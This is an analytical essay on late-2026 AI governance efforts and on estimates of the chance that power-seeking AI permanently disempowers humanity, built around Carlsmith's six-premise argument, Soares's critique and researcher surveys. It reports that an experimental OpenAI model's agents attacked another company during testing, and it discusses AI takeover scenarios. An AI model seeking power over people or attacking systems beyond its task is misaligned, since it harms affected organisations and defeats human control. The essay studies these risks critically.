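On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee that oversees the rest. The companies did not give up any training or delay any release by signing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding".

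The outside auditors could still help rivals trust one another's promises. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so a pass at one company might mean much less than a pass at another.

Days earlier, the United States and China had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump and Xi Jinping met in China in November. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this.

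Neither the US nor the Chinese government has agreed to slow down. Trump answered Amodei's first essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook" (Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Amodei himself says that any slowdown must not let China overtake the democracies. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for reporting accidents, a more modest but useful step that makes each side a little less likely to mistake the other's accident for an attack.

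The European Union has gone furthest towards binding rules. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model, make a company withdraw a model from the European market, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. But the Act mainly concerns models that companies offer in Europe, and the experimental model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was not on sale anywhere. The Act also sets no limit on how fast a company may improve its models.

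The US Congress had passed no law on frontier AI safety by early December, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would ban superintelligence. Other proposals would make companies follow a safety framework, an idea with some support in both parties. The midterm elections in November improved the prospects for such bills. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That looks like the kind of public reaction Jedlička expects.

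Democrats still lack the votes to pass AI legislation on their own. They will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They need 60 senators to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto whatever they passed. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, so Democrats would need 11 more senators and about 31 more representatives. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as whistleblower protections or a duty to report incidents, might attract that many.

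A law would also need somebody trustworthy to run it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei worries at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would control the kill switch. Le Pogam also expects the big companies to write the rules in their own favour. A waiting period would at least apply to those companies and not to start-ups that train no frontier models. But his worry about officials is fair, because a government that alone decided who could use the strongest AI would have great power over everyone else.

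### A technology that people have held back

People have largely refrained from using one powerful technology, the editing of genes that children inherit. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5, which HIV uses to enter cells. Other scientists condemned him almost unanimously, partly because doctors already had safe ways to stop a father with HIV from infecting his children. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

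Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and that none expressly permitted it. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would do this. A third child was born from He Jiankui's experiment, but no further births are publicly known. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to start such a pregnancy, Russia's health ministry called it premature.

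Several companies now hope to revive embryo editing. Preventive, a San Francisco start-up, has raised about $30 million to study whether the technique can be made safe, and says it won't go beyond research unless it can be. In 2025, three international organisations for cell and gene therapy responded to the growing interest by calling for a ten-year moratorium.

Restraint in editing human embryos has lasted mainly because few people had much to gain from doing it. Most couples who carry a serious genetic disease can avoid passing it on by choosing among unedited embryos, and no army fears defeat by a rival that edits babies' genes. There are also clear risks for those involved. If something goes wrong, a particular child suffers and the doctor responsible can be identified, and clinics can lose their licences. The practice was not easy to police. He Jiankui needed only a small team, a fertility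 clinic and some forged paperwork, and the world found out when he announced what he had done.

AI has almost none of these advantages. Anthropic has described to investors a possible market of more than $30 trillion. Refusing AI would mean giving up medical treatments and economic growth that many people want, and the US and Chinese governments both see it as a source of military strength. AI may also harm people who never used the product, and they may be unable to tell which company caused the harm.

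AI should be easier to police in one respect, because training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, which only a few firms can make. Governments could license large data centres much as they license clinics. Enforcement is harder after training, because anyone who obtains a copy of the model can run it with far fewer chips. Robots, like AI, are profitable and have military uses, so governments may not want to ban fully automated factories. But such a ban would be easier to enforce than a ban on a computer program, because factories are easier to see than software and nobody can copy a robot by downloading it.

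### Stopping and staying stopped

The pauses of 2026 count against the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. OpenAI stopped training its best models without any promise that Anthropic or Google would do the same. Anthropic delayed its next model while Google was releasing new ones. Both companies seem to have judged that the expected loss from carrying on was larger than the lead they would give up.

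The same reasoning explains why the halts were short. An eleven-day halt sets a company back very little in a race measured in months, and once OpenAI had repaired its systems, it had less to fear from resuming. A company that stops out of fear will resume when the fear passes, even if the danger remains.

Anthropic's November delay is a partial exception, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. He had still been worrying about the Hugging Face attack in September, and a more hostile Congress was about to take office, so the company had other reasons to look careful. But unlike OpenAI in August and September, it acted before anything new had gone wrong.

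Nobody has yet seen what a company will do if a rival overtakes it during a pause. Anthropic may soon have to make that decision. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the company's progress on safety and security by January, and Google may be ahead by then.

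## Carlsmith's estimate and the expert surveys: how likely is it?

Humans have never become subordinate to other minds, so there are no past cases from which to work out how likely it is. Any estimate rests on guesses about questions such as whether companies would keep pausing while a rival pulled ahead. One method is to break the argument into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply. The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Joe Carlsmith wrote while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The other method is to ask many experts for their overall guess.

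### Six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain by holding power over people. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware".

Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so he can multiply them. The last column shows what the final answer would be if that row's premise were certain and the other probabilities stayed the same.

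| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far | Answer if certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| 3. Systems that would seek power against people's wishes are much easier to build than safe ones, and still tempting to use | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
| 4. Some of them do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
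| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of what humanity's future could have been worth | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

The result is about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent.

He gave the third premise only 40 percent because a dangerous system would also have to seem good enough to release, and he expected ordinary testing to show that many were not. He doubted the fourth partly because "warning shots", or smaller failures, would prompt people to act before the damage reached a trillion dollars, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina. Even after damage on that scale, he thought the world was slightly more likely than not to regain control.

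The sixth premise is a judgement about how bad the outcome would be. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) likewise treats permanent disempowerment and existential catastrophe as separate claims. Humans could be subordinate even if the sixth premise were false, so the relevant figure here is the product of the first five premises' probabilities, 5.4 percent.

### Changing one premise

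The estimate rises in proportion to the probability of each premise. The third and fifth premises have the most room to rise. Being certain of either one would raise the estimate to only about 13 percent, and being certain of both would raise it to 32 percent.

Developments since 2021 bear most directly on the first two premises. Companies now sell AI agents that plan and act, and researchers expect human-level AI much sooner than they did. Raising the first premise to 90 percent and the second to 95 percent brings the estimate to 8.4 percent. Even if both were certain, it would be 9.9 percent, so Carlsmith's revised figure must also reflect more worry about the later premises, or about routes the argument doesn't cover.

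The events of 2026 are mixed evidence on the third premise. OpenAI discovered during testing that its experimental model was dangerous, as Carlsmith would have expected, but the testing also let the agents attack another company.

Carlsmith did not claim much precision. His estimate ranged from about 1 percent with low values for all the premises to about 40 percent with high ones, and his best guess moved between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood. He also worried that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who had chosen to work on it because it concerned them.

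### Does multiplying make everything look unlikely?

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares objects that the method pushes the answer down. He points out that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to choose numbers near 50 percent. Multiplying six such numbers gives about 1.6 percent, while multiplying three gives 12.5 percent, so the answer depends on how many steps the writer chose. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

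The underlying mistake is failing to raise the later estimates enough once the earlier steps have come true. Suppose the world is equally likely to handle AI badly or well, and each of three steps towards disaster has a 90 percent chance if it handles AI badly and a 10 percent chance if it handles AI well. Someone who doesn't know which it will be would give each step 50 percent and multiply to get 12.5 percent. The correct answer is 36.5 percent, the average of the chances of all three steps happening in the bad case (72.9 percent) and the good case (0.1 percent). Once the first step has happened, the world is probably handling AI badly, so the second step should get 82 percent and, if that happens too, the third should get 89 percent.

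Carlsmith meant his probabilities to include such revisions, but acknowledged that it is hard to imagine fully believing a premise one doubts. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, assigned them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He admitted that this was a weak test because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises.

He also told Soares that some claims do need many things to go a particular way. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, it is right to multiply the probabilities. The skill lies in dividing an argument at its real uncertainties, and he thought three premises were close to the minimum for this one.

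Soares gave the same six premises probabilities of 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 percent, which multiply to 69 percent. He got 77 percent for the three-premise version, so the extra steps lowered his estimate by 8 points. This suggests that most of the gap between Carlsmith's 5 percent and Soares's 69 percent comes from their different beliefs about AI rather than from the method.

One such belief is about warning shots. Soares thinks that few AI systems will be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so the world may never get a warning on that scale. If it did, he expects people would waste it, as they failed to ban risky virus research after COVID-19. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but replied that the much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island had provoked a strong reaction. The Hugging Face attack did far less than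 a trillion dollars of damage and still led two leading companies to halt some of their work. This is evidence against Soares's view that people would ignore a warning entirely, though he could fairly say that an 11-day halt is close to ignoring it.

Soares also showed that the same arithmetic can make survival look unlikely. Suppose survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. If the probabilities of these are 50, 75 and 60 percent, the chance of getting all three is 22.5 percent. Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive without all three, since even a mediocre research community could solve an easy problem. This is a good reply, but it also applies to his own argument, because AI might disempower people even if one of his premises were false. He had already accepted this, and would have added a percentage point or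 two to his estimate for it.

### Does a good story make everything look likely?

People also make the opposite mistake, overestimating the probability of a long scenario when they judge it as a whole. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave higher estimates, although an invasion was only one way a break could happen. The added detail made the story easier to imagine and so easier to believe.

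Scenarios of AI takeover are open to this mistake, especially when they describe events month by month. Multiplying helps to correct it because the writer has to assign a probability to every step. Carlsmith felt that his argument described "a very specific way things could go", and that visions of this sort usually turn out to be wrong.

A plausible story can also contain a weak step. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad examines attempts to prove mathematically that having a goal leads to seeking power. He sets out five challenges to such proofs and applies them to two of them, one of which Soares co-wrote. Even a sound proof that power is useful for most goals would not show that seizing it is worth the risk. If most AI systems would do better to obey because resistance would probably fail, the probabilities Carlsmith gives his third and fourth premises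 should be lower.

Both mistakes happen, and nobody can say which is larger in this case. A sensible precaution is to estimate the overall probability both directly and step by step, then look for the reason if the two answers differ.

### What the estimate leaves out

Carlsmith's premises cover four of the six conditions. The first premise is about superior ability, and the third and fourth are about aims that people did not set. The second and fourth concern whether people stop the process, and the fifth requires that they fail to stop it and that the result lasts.

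Robots don't have a separate premise, but they would affect the fifth, because machines that still needed electricians and miners could not easily disempower humanity permanently. That dependence may not lower the estimate much with a deadline of 2070. If Binder's calculations are even roughly right, automated industry could grow to the necessary size within a decade or two after capable robots arrive. Human enhancement would also affect the fifth premise if it let people keep up with machines, but embryo selection and brain implants give little reason to expect that.

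Carlsmith's argument mostly doesn't cover gradual handover, which can happen even when every AI system does what its owner asks. In that case, the third and fourth premises are false. He also explicitly leaves out cases in which AI gives power to the wrong people. His estimate therefore covers only takeover, and the other routes add to the overall risk of human subordination.

Suppose the chance of takeover is 5 percent, the chance of a gradual handover is 10 percent and the chance of rule by an enhanced minority is 1 percent. The last two numbers are invented for the example. If the routes are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.99, or about 85 percent. That leaves about a 15 percent chance that at least one occurs, roughly three times the chance of takeover alone.

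Correlation between the dangers lowers the total probability here, whereas correlation between the steps in a chain raises the probability of the whole chain. If the same weak governments would permit both takeover and handover, the two dangers would occur largely in the same possible futures, and the total could be as low as 10 percent. It cannot be lower than the probability of the most likely route.

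### What AI researchers say

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers on this question four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading venues. Its general question asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent. The mean was higher, at 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very high numbers. Another version asked how likely this outcome was to result from human inability to control advanced AI, which is closer to the claim examined here. Depending on the version of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

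The wording does not quite match subordination. It includes extinction, which could happen without anything taking charge, and it may exclude a future in which people live comfortably under machine rule, since that might not seem as severe as extinction. So a researcher who thought such a future very likely could honestly answer 1 percent.

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer to the general question doubled to 10 percent, while the mean rose only to 18.3 percent. Across the three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave one of at least 25 percent.

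Only about a tenth of the 19,874 published researchers invited replied, so worried researchers may be overrepresented. If they were twice as likely to reply, the 51 percent of respondents who gave at least a 10 percent chance would still represent about 34 percent of everyone invited. The survey probably also includes too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less. It took place in 2024, before the break-ins of 2026.

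Small changes in the wording of a question can affect forecasts more than who answers it. In the same survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of beating people at every task by 2042, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2098, although the two events sound much alike. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of such framing effects and adds that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

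A self-selected audience can give a very different answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people at a Harvard event answered nearly the same general question. Before the event, their mean answer was 50.5 percent, three times the researchers' mean in 2023.

This is a reason for caution about the estimates company researchers made public in the autumn of 2026. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with 12 current and former staff of the leading laboratories. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances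 to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 percent, and called that absurdly high. These people know the systems well, but the interviewers say that safety staff are over-represented, and many people join safety teams because they are already worried.

### Why arguing did not settle it

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion would bring forecasters closer to agreement. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various threats to humanity, who spent several months making forecasts, debating them in teams and revising them. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the institute's report on the tournament, puts the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among AI experts. The debate did little to narrow this gap.

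The institute then brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and had them examine the disagreement for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports that the worried group's median estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent.

The sceptics and the worried failed to converge mainly because they expected similar things in the near future. If one side had predicted disaster by 2025 and the other had not, events would soon have shown who was wrong. They disagreed about what would happen decades later and about which assumptions to start from. Sceptics tended to start from humanity's long record of surviving new technologies, and wanted very strong evidence before expecting anything different. The worried usually began with the thought that a more capable kind of mind is unlike any earlier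 technology. Neither side changes its view much when it can fit a new argument into what it already believes.

The superforecasters earned their good record on questions that were resolved within a few years, so it does not settle whose forecasts of catastrophe are more reliable. The experts knew more about AI but have no comparable record supporting their forecasts.

### Ten percent of what?

By late 2026, many people were quoting a risk of about 10 percent, but for quite different events. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports another such estimate, from a panel of more than 270 experts assembled by the MIT AI Risk Initiative.

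| Source | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's revision | AI seeks power and permanently disempowers humanity | By 2070 | Over 10% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 survey | Extinction, or disempowerment as severe | No deadline | Median of 10% |
| Hubinger | Human extinction from AI | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| MIT panel | More than a million deaths, or losses over $100 billion | Five years, without more safeguards | 10% |

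Losses of $100 billion would be smaller than those from Hurricane Katrina and could happen without any machine ruling anyone, so people can agree on the number without agreeing about the danger. The estimates are also not independent, because the people making them read one another's work, and someone who is unsure may repeat a figure they have heard.

The numbers are more useful for comparison. If similar people answer the same survey question a year apart and the median doubles, opinion has probably changed, whatever the true risk. Critics can likewise use Carlsmith's six numbers to show which premise is wrong and work out how much that matters.

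The estimates can also help people decide whether a precaution is worthwhile, as long as the answer does not depend on a precise figure. Suppose a two-year delay in building more powerful AI would cut the risk of permanent disempowerment by a fifth. The delay would remove 2 percentage points of risk for someone who starts from an estimate of 10 percent, but only 0.2 for someone who starts from 1 percent. They might reasonably disagree about the delay, but even a 1 percent chance of permanently losing control would justify letting outside evaluators into the laboratories.
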